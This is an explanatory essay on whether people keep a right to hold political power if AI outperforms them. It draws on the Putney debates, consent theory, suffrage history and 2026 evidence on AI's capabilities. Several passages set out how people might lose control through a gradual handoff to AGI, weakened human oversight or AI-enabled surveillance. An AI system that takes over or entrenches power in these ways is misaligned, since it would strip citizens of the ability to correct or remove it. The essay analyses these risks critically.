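# Whether people keep a right to hold power when AI outperforms them

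## What a right to hold power is and what might ground it

A right to hold power is a moral claim to a share in making and revising the decisions that bind everyone in a society. In a democracy, most adults exercise this right mainly by voting, and they keep the vote even if they lose their jobs or vote foolishly. Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies the right. Artificial intelligence raises a simple version of their dispute, which is why a person should still have a vote if a machine does their job and would vote more wisely.

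Whether people keep a right to hold power matters even before an AI that outperforms them exists. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a computer system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. Governing is largely the cognitive work of designing, implementing and enforcing rules, so a system better than most people at all cognitive work would very probably govern better too. They expect people to hand it power for that reason. Clubs, schools and agencies would give it particular tasks, then let it choose which tasks to pursue, and eventually it would set a society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal call this an "absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". In their account, people give up power because the system performs well, without anyone seizing it, so it matters whether good performance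 is a reason to give power up.

Older political theory could leave partly unsettled what grounds a right to hold power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly equal mental abilities. While that is true, those who think people should rule because they judge well enough can often support the same constitution as those who think people should rule because they are equals. The two groups could no longer agree on who should rule if a machine were better at everything.

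### Good treatment and a share in power

The police should protect a tourist, and the courts should hear her if someone cheats her, but she has no vote in the country she is visiting. She lacks political standing, the status of someone who may claim a say in governing as well as decent treatment. An AI system that kept everyone fed, safe and healthy would go a long way towards meeting people's claim to decent treatment, but it would not meet their claim to a say in governing.

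Some theories seem to give people only a weak claim to a say. Under Evan Fox-Decent's fiduciary theory, which Rost considers the most favorable to a governing AI, a state is roughly a trustee for its people. Its authority comes from its obligations to them, whether or not they chose it. But the theory also requires that the arrangement remain revocable. Somebody must therefore hold the power to revoke it, which is itself a small share in power.

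Being consulted also falls short of having a share of power. AI companies have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave, and Lazar and Pascal say these exercises have led to some improvements. But they object that whoever accepts "inputs" still controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. An AI government could poll every citizen daily and follow most of the answers without giving anyone a right to overrule it.

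Both individuals and peoples can hold a right to power, and either can lose it without the other losing it. Suppose a state takes away one woman's vote because an AI system predicts the consequences of elections better than she does. The people still governs itself, but the state may have wronged her. Now suppose everyone keeps an equal vote, but the parliament they elect can only advise an AI system that makes the laws. No citizen has less power than another, but the people has lost self-determination, its right to govern itself whether or not others would govern it better. This distinction also affects the arguments for a right to power. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, so a person who loses hers loses very little influence, and any serious complaint she has is probably about her status. But a people that loses control of its laws loses nearly all its influence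 at once.

A moral right also differs from a legal one. Singapore's constitution does not expressly state a right to vote, but the government has inferred one from other provisions. In 2009 the law minister, K. Shanmugam, told Parliament that the vote could not be a mere privilege, because a privilege implies some institution above the citizens with the power to grant it, and a free country has no such institution. He was making a moral argument about where the legal right comes from. The AI question calls for the same kind of argument, because pointing to a constitution does not answer someone who proposes to amend it.

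People can hold the right without deciding everything themselves. Voters leave interest rates to central bankers, who know more about them. Rost explains that this kind of delegation works because legislators can monitor the bank's performance and take the power back. The words "and revising" in the definition are therefore important, and they would matter most in a handoff, the deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems.

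### Two ways of being useful

"Usefulness" covers two things that AI could overtake at different times. Productive contribution is what a person adds to output, defence or public revenue. Competence here means the ability to make correct political decisions. A retired judge may add nothing to this year's output but have excellent judgement about a criminal code, while a first-rate welder may not know what a tariff does. Similarly, robots might take over factory work while people remained the better legislators, or an AI adviser might outperform every finance minister while people still repaired the plumbing.

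Competence raises a problem that contribution doesn't, because calling one voter more competent than another assumes that political questions have better and worse answers. That assumption seems reasonable when the question is whether a vaccine programme will reduce deaths. It is less reasonable when people are choosing how much liberty to give up for security, since the vote may partly decide the society's aims. A machine could be far better than people at the first kind of question without being better in any clear sense at the second.

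### Why rulers share power and why they should

Contribution also gives people leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding labour, taxes, military service or obedience. Leverage can explain why the powerful have shared power, and some social scientists think democracy depends on citizens' economic leverage. Whether the powerful ought to share power is a separate question.

In June 1215 King John of England promised in Magna Carta not to levy certain taxes without the common counsel of the kingdom, because his barons had rebelled and held London. If that force were also the barons' whole justification for having a say, their claim would have to weaken whenever the king found soldiers elsewhere. By the end of August the Pope had annulled the charter at John's request, and John went back to war with hired troops from the Continent in his army. Those troops affected what the barons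 could extract from him, but not whether a king should tax people without asking them.

The barons could have made a better argument, that people who pay for a kingdom deserve a voice in it. This appeals to fairness, so even a king with an invincible army would owe them a reply. Contributing can therefore give people both leverage and a claim to power based on fairness, but evidence that it gives them one is not evidence that it gives them the other.

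Conversely, even if people have an unconditional right to govern themselves, they may not go on doing so. If AI systems came to do the work, pay for the state and staff the army, citizens might keep their full right but have little means of defending it. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) lists the gradual disempowerment of most people among the dangers of AI. The phrase refers to a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. A theory of leverage can help forecast that loss, but calling it an injustice requires an account of what grounds the right.

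### Five proposed grounds

The argument from contribution holds that those who keep a society going with their work, taxes or military service should share in directing it. If AI is better at everything and cheap enough to use, most people contribute little, and their claim to a share of power weakens or disappears. That claim might pass to the owners of the machines. A defender can appeal to what people contributed in the past, but this reply gets weaker with each generation that has worked less than the one before.

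Competence justifies popular rule only to the extent that the people decide well. Rost cites Hélène Landemore's argument that a diverse group deliberating together does better than individual experts. Those who doubt this may prefer epistocracy, rule by those who know more or are more likely to decide correctly. If an AI system decided better than any expert or assembly, both groups would have to favour it, unless they denied that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. David Estlund denies this, calling the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". His objection blocks the argument that an AI has a right to rule because it decides better, but it does not by itself show that people have such a right.

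On the consent view, power over people is legitimate when they agree to it. The agreement may be actual, as when they vote for a constitution; tacit, as when they stay in a country and use its roads; or hypothetical, meaning that reasonable people would agree if asked. Requiring actual consent gives people firm protection against a superior AI, because they may refuse its rule just as a patient may refuse a brilliant surgeon. It also allows them to give up their power. Hypothetical consent protects them much less, because a defender of AI rule can say that reasonable people would accept the better ruler.

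Others locate the value in governing together as equals. Lazar and Pascal, for example, write that in a democracy the people are sovereign and should stand as equals. If the value lies in taking part, a better decision-maker cannot supply it once people stop deciding. Equality alone gives a less certain reason to object to AI rule. Relational equality is the ideal that no one stands above or below another in rank or power, and if an AI system ruled everyone alike, no human would rank above any other. An egalitarian who objects must either count the AI as a superior or add that people need an active part in ruling. Philip Pettit's idea of domination helps to explain how the AI could count as a superior. On his account, people are dominated when they are subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used badly. Rost applies this idea to a perfectly benevolent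 superintelligence and concludes that it would still dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest what it did.

Dignity, finally, is a worth that every human being has equally, regardless of performance. To explain how people who are unequal in other ways can have equal worth, philosophers often appeal to a range property, which everyone above a threshold has equally, however far above it they are. For example, a house in the middle of a city is no more inside the city than a house just within its boundary. Human dignity is therefore unaffected even if AI is better at everything. The weak point is the step from dignity to power. The tourist has as much dignity as the citizens around her but has no vote, so an argument from dignity needs a further premise, perhaps that ruling adults permanently without giving them any say treats them as less than full persons.

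### How far AI outperforms people at the end of 2026

Superior machines most directly threaten claims to power based on contribution and competence. The evidence shows that AI systems have improved very fast at paid work that a person can do entirely at a computer. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI systems 240 real freelance jobs, and professionals judge whether the results match the freelancers' own. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), the best system succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs in October 2025 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026. The test omits manual work, conversations with clients and assignments that last for months. The research institute Epoch AI tested AI systems on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch*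 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on 26 October that the two best systems scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) included newer models and found that none of the six tested met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

AI systems still depend on people, even inside the companies that build them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check much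 of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

National employment figures show no collapse in the demand for people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that American unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, while the number of people employed slipped from 163.8 million to 163.6 million. The lower unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is, because the labour force shrank by about a million over the same year. Some of the demand also comes from the AI boom itself. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the year's growth in factory and construction work to the building of data centres, and those jobs may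 not last once the centres are built. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has already made most workers superfluous.

The claim that AI can do your job is therefore true of some computer work but false of the economy as a whole. There is less evidence that AI would vote more wisely, because none of these tests measures political judgement, and designing a good logo or tidying a large dataset is little evidence of it. Both claims remain suppositions, but we can debate the grounds for a right to hold power now, because they already affect people's claims to a vote. If a vote depends on contribution, a person too ill to work already lacks one of the claims that her neighbours have, and if it depends on competence, so does a healthy voter who never follows the news.

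## The Putney debates on property, service and consent

In the autumn of 1647, soldiers and officers of the English Parliament's army met at Putney, near London, and argued about who should have a vote. The army had defeated King Charles I in a civil war. Oliver Cromwell, Henry Ireton and other senior officers had then tried to negotiate a settlement that kept a strong monarchy and the House of Lords. According to *The Putney Debates 1647*, a website about the meetings, those terms lost them the support of the Levellers, an alliance of radical soldiers and civilians who wanted "one man, one vote". The main debate on voting took place on 29 October, and a transcript survives in *Extract from the debates at the General Council of the Army, Putney*.

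The debate began with a Leveller paper that proposed dividing seats in Parliament according to the number of inhabitants. Ireton asked whether this meant every inhabitant would vote. Maximilian Petty, a civilian Leveller, said it did, for all who had not lost their birthright. Nobody at the meeting proposed votes for women.

### A permanent interest in the kingdom

In the counties, a man could vote only if he owned freehold land worth forty shillings a year. Ireton wanted to keep the vote for people with a "permanent fixed interest in this kingdom", by which he meant landowners and the freemen of trading towns, whose livelihoods tied them to one place. He accepted that anyone born in England could claim air, the use of the highways and the protection of the law. But foreigners could claim these too and had no right to choose lawmakers, so Ireton's position gave the English poor no more political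 standing than foreigners.

Ireton's test has little to do with what a man produces, since an idle landowner passes it and a busy tenant does not. Petty complained that a man could hold a lease worth £100 a year and have no vote. Nicholas Cowling, an army official, knew of a tanner in Staines who was worth £3,000 and could not vote, while a tanner in Reading worth three horseskins could. The test also does not rank those who pass it. Ireton pointed out that a man with forty shillings a year had as great a voice in choosing the county's member as a man with ten thousand pounds. He was treating a permanent interest as a range property, meaning one that everyone above a threshold has equally, but his threshold excluded five people in six, by Colonel Nathaniel Rich's estimate.

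Ireton and Rich feared that the five men in six who had little or no property would vote to take the property of the sixth. Ireton also argued on principle that if a man has a natural right to vote, whatever the law says, he seems to have the same natural right to any food or land he sees. Colonel Thomas Rainborough, the leading radical among the officers, replied that God had protected property by forbidding theft. Ireton answered that only human law, not the commandment, settles who owns what, and he did not want the foundations of that law disturbed.

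Rainborough based the right to vote on consent. "The poorest he that is in England has a life to live", he said, as much as the greatest. He argued that anyone who is to live under a government should therefore first agree to it, and that a man who has had no voice in it owes it no strict obedience. His brother, Major William Rainborough, added that governments exist to protect persons as well as estates, and that his person was dearer to him than his estate. Ireton's argument that having something at stake entitles people to a vote then supports a wider vote, because everyone whom the law can imprison or hang has a great deal at stake, with or without land.

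### Soldiers who had risked their lives

Edward Sexby, sent by a regiment to speak for it, argued that soldiers should have the vote because of their service. Thousands of them had little property, he said, but they had risked their lives to recover their rights as Englishmen. He argued that if they had no right in the kingdom, they had been "mere mercenary soldiers". He said the poor had preserved the kingdom and now wanted what they had fought for.

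Sexby, a radical, argued on behalf of the poor that their contribution entitled them to a say. Such arguments are more familiar from large taxpayers who want a larger say, but this one worked well against Ireton. Rainborough pointed out that some men had spent their estates on Parliament's cause, so a property test would take the vote from them because they had given so much.

But Sexby also called the vote a birthright, which is hard to reconcile with basing it on service. A man who stayed at home has as good a right as a veteran if birth is enough, but no claim if service is required. The day before, a soldier whom the clerk recorded only as "Buff-Coat" had come close to accepting that the right depended on service. In *The Putney Debates* (1951), an edition of the army secretary William Clarke's papers, Buff-Coat says it would be strange if soldiers could not have these privileges for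 themselves, even if the whole kingdom could not.

Ireton replied that the soldiers had fought to stop one man's will from being law. They would now live under laws made by an elected parliament and would be free to trade and acquire estates, but nobody had promised them an equal vote. That is a better answer to someone who claims his side of a bargain than to someone who says that those who bear the burdens of a war should share in decisions about the peace. Conscripts had made no bargain, and Rainborough observed that the state forced poor men into the army but exempted freeholders. If machines did the fighting, later generations could still use Sexby's argument from birth, but not his argument from service.

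### Servants and people living on alms

Late in the debate, Cromwell asked whether the Levellers would exclude servants and people who received alms. Petty said they would, because such people "depend upon the will of other men and should be afraid to displease them", and because a master's vote already covered his servants and apprentices. On this view, giving a servant a vote would in effect give his master a second one.

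Petty's reason also does not depend on how much a man contributes. A servant who works fourteen hours a day contributes a great deal but cannot vote, because his master can dismiss him. Ireton accepted the same principle, saying that liberty required electors who did not depend on others, since dependent men would give it away. He and Petty disagreed about how much property a man needed before he could vote as he liked.

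According to Spartacus Educational's *Putney Debates*, the meeting agreed to give the vote to all men except servants and alms-takers, and the debates ended on 8 November. The compromise never became law, and historians still disagree about how many men it would have excluded. C. B. Macpherson argued in 1962 that the Levellers used "servants" to mean everyone who worked for wages, while many later historians think they meant mainly those who lived in their masters' households.

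Two centuries later, John Stuart Mill defended a similar exclusion. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) proposed extending the vote to most adults but refusing it to anyone who had recently lived on parish relief, the local support for the poor. Petty thought that a man living on alms would vote as his benefactors wished, but Mill thought he would vote himself more of their money. Mill wrote that someone who cannot support himself by his labour "abdicates his claim to equal rights" with those who support him, and that they may fairly manage the common business without him because he brings nothing to it. By then, the argument for exclusion had largely shifted from the poor's dependence to their lack of contribution.

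Britain's Reform Act of 1832 barred men who had received parish relief in the previous year from voting in the boroughs. Parliament removed the disqualification in stages. In 1885 it exempted people who had received only medical relief, and when it created old-age pensions in 1908, it provided that drawing one would not disqualify anyone from voting. The Representation of the People Act 1918 ended the disqualification for poor relief.

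### Living on payments from an AI-run economy

Suppose AI systems did nearly all the work and most citizens lived on payments from what the systems produced. Mill's rule would disqualify almost everyone and leave government to the owners of the machines. Petty's rule would have the same result if whoever made the payments could stop them at will. Both men were thinking of a minority of dependants in a society where many others supported themselves. Neither rule looks sensible once most people are dependent, but it is still worth asking where each argument goes wrong.

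Petty was right that fear can corrupt a vote. The best reply is that this fear comes from the payer's power to stop the money at will, so a society should remove that power and let dependent people keep the vote. The pension law of 1908 did roughly this. A pensioner relied on public money as much as a pauper did, but he had a legal right to it, and no official could lawfully stop it because of his politics. The secret ballot, which Britain adopted in 1872, also protects voters because a master cannot easily punish them for a vote he cannot see.

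These remedies protect individual voters better than they protect a whole electorate. If one company funded everyone's payments, it could threaten to cut them for the entire country if it disliked an election result, without knowing how anyone had voted. Citizens would therefore need some legal control over the source of the money as well as a right to receive it. Taking away their votes would make them even more dependent.

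Mill's argument needs a different reply, because it assumes that the money belongs to the taxpayers before the vote. Ireton told the meeting that "Constitution founds property", meaning that human law decides who owns what. This helps his opponents, because law would also decide how much of the machines' output belonged to their owners and how much to the public. The owners cannot cite their ownership as a reason that only they should write that law. Mill's complaint about people who do not live by their own labour would also apply to many of the owners, since their machines would do the work.

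### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

John Wildman, another civilian Leveller, wanted the meeting to settle whether the law can justly bind a person who has not consented to the people who make it. Ireton said it can. He argued that a foreigner who enjoys the protection of English law must obey it, though he may leave if he dislikes it, and that a propertyless Englishman is in the same position.

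John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) accommodates both views. Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under political power without his own consent. Everyone who forms a political community must agree to join it. After that the majority decides, because a community that needed unanimity for each decision would dissolve almost at once. Parents cannot consent for their children, so each person must consent separately when they come of age.

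Few people consent openly, so Locke distinguished express consent from tacit consent. He held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways tacitly consents to its laws. Such a person must obey only while he enjoys those benefits, and he becomes a member of the society only by an express promise. Locke's tacit consent therefore supports a duty to obey more readily than a right to a say, which was close to Ireton's position on the poor.

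David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), argued that consent explains very little about real governments. Nearly all of them began in conquest or usurpation, and most subjects have no memory of promising anything. Staying in a country shows consent only if people are free to leave, and a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not. We might as well say that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying on board, even if he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Hume added that people live under a usurper just as they do under a lawful king, so if residence counts as consent, the usurper has it too.

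Hume's last objection is that a promise to obey the government adds nothing to our duty to obey it. He held that we must keep promises because society could not survive otherwise, but that is equally a reason to obey the government.

Hume's example of a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea, is a serious problem for tacit consent. Someone who relies on an AI-run hospital and power grid because there are no others has not agreed to let AI govern her, and if every country adopted such systems, she could not emigrate to avoid them. The example is also a problem for Ireton's argument that the poor should not vote because they could take themselves and their money elsewhere. If the poor cannot leave, their interest in the kingdom is as permanent as any landowner's, and in an AI economy the owners of the machines might be the ones who could move.

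Hume's case against actual consent was weaker. He called it the "best and most sacred" foundation of government and objected only that it was rare. A Leveller could agree that it was rare and conclude that most governments have lacked a proper title to rule. Hume himself held that we should obey government because society needs it. This gives people a reason to put up with a ruler but no claim to a share in ruling, and an AI system that kept order well could meet the same need.

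Some philosophers avoid Hume's historical objection by asking what people would agree to. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1793 that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone as a real one does. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned its value, you cannot make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. An imagined agreement is useful mainly for drawing attention to the reasons for an arrangement. Someone who says that reasonable people would accept a wise AI ruler is therefore arguing from competence, because the reason offered is that the AI would rule well.

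Actual consent does not depend on productivity, since a person who produces nothing can refuse to be governed as well as anyone else. Locke derived natural equality from people's shared species and faculties, in a passage reprinted in *Excerpts from John Locke's Second Treatise of Government*. Hypothetical consent can depend on productivity if the agreement is imagined in certain ways. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) describes a bargain among self-interested people who each expect to gain from cooperating. People with nothing to offer have no place in that bargain, and the owners of fully productive machines would have little reason to admit them. Rawls's choosers would have more reason to protect people living on payments, because any chooser might turn out to be such a person.

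### Consent that people can no longer withdraw

Thomas Hobbes held that subjects who had authorised a sovereign could not take the authority back. Locke also held that express consent made a person a permanent member of a community, unless the government dissolved or formally cut that person off, but he thought rulers held their power for the public good. He supposed that early peoples often gave one man, usually their best general, power without stated limits because they trusted him. In his account, later rulers developed interests of their own, and people had to find ways to restrain them. Subjects can restrain a king who needs their taxes and military service, but they may lack that leverage over an AI system that needs neither.

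Locke's view that parents cannot bind their children is the best argument in consent theory against an irrevocable handoff of power to AI. Suppose every living adult voted for permanent rule by an AI system. A child born the next day would still be entitled to give or refuse consent on growing up, but her refusal would change nothing if nobody could remove the system. Hume's answer to arguments of this kind was that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms, so newcomers must mostly accept the constitution they find if there is to be stability. This is a fair defence of constitutions that are hard to change, but not of ones that are impossible to change.

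It is harder to say whether the adults could bind themselves. A patient under anaesthetic cannot withdraw her consent, yet the surgeon may carry on because she agreed to a particular operation that will end in a few hours. A people that handed over all its future decisions would be agreeing, for an unlimited time, to things it could not foresee. The officers and Levellers argued over a related problem on the first day at Putney. Cromwell wanted to establish what the army had already promised before considering the Leveller paper. According to Clarke, Wildman replied that an unjust promise binds nobody, and that a person who has come to see more clearly may honestly go back on his word. Without limits, Wildman's rule would make promises worthless, but it is more reasonable for a grant of open-ended power, because people learn what they have agreed to only after the ruler has started ruling.

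If people cannot refuse a ruler, human or AI, their approval is evidence that they are content, but it does little to show that they have authorised that ruler. Hume noted, for example, that the Roman world was grateful to Augustus for an authority he had established by violence. Consent given years ago may explain how a system came to power, but it cannot show that today's citizens agree to it.

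People could have a constitutional right to dismiss an AI system and still be unable to exercise it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AGI could push societies towards a "despotic Leviathan" by strengthening the state's powers of surveillance and control. Citizens might then find it too dangerous to organise against the system. Lazar and Pascal describe a less violent way of losing control, arguing from decades of experience with automation that people who hand over a task and plan to step in at critical moments usually fail to do so. They think supervision by other AI systems would not solve the problem, because democratic institutions run by people must be able to exercise control and others must expect them to.

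Productivity helps explain why rulers seek consent, though it played no part in justifying the need for consent. Hume thought the earliest rulers needed consent because people were nearly equal in strength, so no one man could subdue a multitude. That explanation would fail if a ruler had an army of machines, but people would have the same right to refuse.

### Consent to building superintelligence

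People who might be unable to withdraw consent later have more reason to insist on being asked at the start. Lazar and Pascal ask whether a democracy should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They complain that public debate has focused on guardrails for how companies build AGI and neglected whether to build it. A few people at very few companies are making that decision for everyone, which Lazar and Pascal call self-evidently undemocratic. They reject the idea that AGI is inevitable, citing human cloning as a technology that societies have held back.

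Voters can usually regulate a product after they have seen what it does, and Lazar and Pascal's case is strongest if AGI could take that opportunity away. Otherwise, one might object that companies develop most technologies, including the smartphone, without asking the public first. Lazar and Pascal also doubt that a company can represent the public by reforming itself. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the money will determine its priorities whatever its legal structure. If the public did choose AGI, they think the only reliably democratic way to build it would probably include a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

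If citizens freely voted to build a system that then took over all important decisions, the result would be undemocratic even though the process was democratic. Lazar and Pascal therefore say that AGI could be safe in the ordinary sense and still not be safe for democracy. In his 2026 slides for a talk, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar lists whether to build AGI as the first big question of governance and calls it under-examined, though "less so now the backlash has begun".

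By then a public campaign had made consent an explicit condition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the ban until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. It also requires "strong public buy-in", so the public could refuse a system even if every scientist agreed it was safe.

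The signatories have little else in common. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to TPUSA, a conservative activist group. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes another signatory, Prince Harry. Andrea Miotti, who runs a group campaigning for a ban, names Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. TPUSA counted more than 29,000 signatures at the launch, and the total on the statement's website later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

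A long list of signatures shows that many people want the public to have a say, but not what the public would decide. The institute's own poll offers some evidence. Futurism reported that about 64% of Americans surveyed thought nobody should build superintelligence until it could be proven safe or controllable, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Those who wanted proof of safety first might welcome a safe superintelligence, or might still object to living under one. The statement includes no way to measure "buy-in", and no rule for whose support counts or what should happen if the public changes its mind after the ban has ended.

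Legislation would be a more formal way to give or refuse consent than a poll. Miotti reports that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties. The bill would also require the government to seek an international ban. Without an international ban, British voters could refuse to have a superintelligence built in Britain and still have to live with one built in another country.

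## How workers, soldiers and women won the vote

At the start of the nineteenth century, small elites governed most Western countries. About a hundred years later, most of those countries let nearly all men vote, and women's suffrage soon followed. Sexby had argued at Putney that soldiers earned a say by their service, and the later history could be read the same way. Industry needed workers and states needed mass armies, so perhaps rulers gave both groups the vote in return. If so, AI that replaced workers and soldiers would remove the rulers' reason for giving them the vote, but it might or might not remove the people's claim to it.

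### Why a rich elite would share power

A poor majority that can vote can tax the rich, so why did the rich ever agree to let the poor vote? The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich did so to prevent revolution. They modeled this as a game that the rich and the poor play repeatedly.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich govern at first. In most periods a revolt would gain the poor nothing, but now and then a war or a slump makes it worthwhile. The rich see whether it is worthwhile, then decide whether to extend the vote. If they keep power, they also decide how much to tax themselves to benefit the poor. The poor then decide whether to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds and that the rich lose everything, although the fighting destroys part of the economy.

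When there is no threat of revolution, the rich pay the poor nothing. When there is a threat, they would rather pay than face a revolution, and the payments cost them less in the long run than democracy would. But the poor know that the payments will stop when the threat passes, because nothing can make the rich keep a promise to continue them. If threats are rare, brief payments are worth less to the poor than taking over the economy for good, so they revolt.

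The vote solves this problem because it lets the poor set taxes themselves, in quiet periods as well as dangerous ones. The rich pay more than they would like but keep much of their wealth.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a constant threat of revolt is less likely to win the poor the vote than an occasional one. If the poor can nearly always threaten revolt, they can expect the rich to keep giving them money, so they have less need of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

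### An illustration, before and after automation

In an invented example, ten rich people receive 700 of a total yearly income of 1,000, and 90 poor people share the other 300, or 3.33 each. A successful revolt destroys half of all income and splits the rest among the poor, who get 5.56 each. Unlike in the original model, a revolt can also fail, which leaves the poor with nothing. Revolt therefore raises the poor's expected income only if its chance of success is above 0.6 (3.33 ÷ 5.56).

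Suppose a lost war raises p to 0.9 for one year. A revolt that year is then worth an average of 5 a year to each poor person from then on. The rich offer each of them 2 a year, the most they can raise before people start hiding income from the tax collector. That would bring each poor person's income to 5.33, which is better than revolt if it lasts. But if such opportunities to revolt come one year in ten and the rich pay only in those years, each poor person's income will average 3.53 in later years. The poor would do better to revolt now, unless they get the vote and can collect the 2 every year. If the opportunities came nine years in ten, their income would average 5.13, so they could accept the payments without the vote.

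Now suppose automation cuts the income of the poor to 0.33 each while total income stays at 1,000. A successful revolt still gives them 5.56 each. Because they have much less to lose, revolt is now worthwhile whenever p, the chance of success, exceeds 0.06. But automation may also reduce p, if machines guard the buildings, watch for conspiracies and do the fighting. If p fell from 0.7 to 0.05, the poor would no longer be a threat, despite being ten times poorer.

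The rich now hold 970, so they could pay every poor person 3 a year. That would restore the old incomes of the poor and still leave the rich with the 700 they had before. In the model, though, the rich pay only when they are afraid.

Automation also removes the option to strike, because people whose work nobody needs have no labour to withhold. A strike can cost employers a great deal without violence, and workers can call it off once they have won. Without it, people would have to rely on more dangerous methods, and a government would find it easier to justify using force against them.

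Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the rich cannot choose repression and cannot take the vote back once they have given it. The second assumption is reasonable if political parties have formed and excluding their supporters would cause serious trouble, but less so if those supporters can no longer cause trouble.

### Riots before the Reform Act of 1832

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced parliamentary reform in 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He added that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite historians who connect Britain's wider reform of 1867 with riots in Hyde Park the year before, and Sweden's reform of 1918 with workers' protests. This is useful evidence, but politicians who want a reform for other reasons may talk about revolution to frighten opponents into supporting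 it.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolution changed votes. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm labourers in England burned haystacks, demanded money from farmers and broke threshing machines. People called these the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing, whose name appeared on threatening letters. Most happened between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on reform, because the Whigs supported the reform bill and most Tories opposed it.

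Aidt and Franck took a list of 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the counts with the share of seats that the Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831, allowing for earlier Whig support and local conditions. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in that share. The average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections, and they estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, although 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths.

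Aidt and Franck checked whether labourers had simply rioted more in places that were already turning towards reform. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, before most of the riots took place, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect in 1831. Because the riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used travelling time from Sevenoaks to pick out differences in rioting that probably had nothing to do with local politics. This method gave a larger effect, big enough to explain the whole increase in the Whig share.

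The study covers only one of the five stages at which, by its account, the bill could have failed. Still, it is good evidence that violence by people without votes changed how voters behaved.

It is much less clear that the vote was a reward, because the Swing rioters did not receive it. The Act of 1832 gave the vote to better-off householders in the towns and tenants in the counties, and farm labourers had to wait until 1884. The rioters had influence because they frightened voters by destroying property, not because they were especially useful, as threshing machines were making their labour less valuable. People can therefore keep some leverage after losing their economic value, at least until the government suppresses them, as troops eventually suppressed the riots.

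Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, dispute the view that the Act was a concession to a revolutionary threat. They argue that the Whigs wanted to constrain the executive so they could strengthen the state's powers of repression, and that large investments in policing followed almost immediately. If this is right, the reforms that widened the vote also made later riots easier to put down.

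### An elite that wanted better government

An elite might also widen the vote without fearing anyone. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a candidate in a small electorate can win by giving jobs and favours to the few voters who might change sides. Other members of the elite help pay for these favours but receive few of them. In a much larger electorate, the same money buys favours too small to sway most people, so candidates do better by promising something that benefits everyone, such as clean water. Once such benefits are valuable enough, most of the elite gain from a wider vote.

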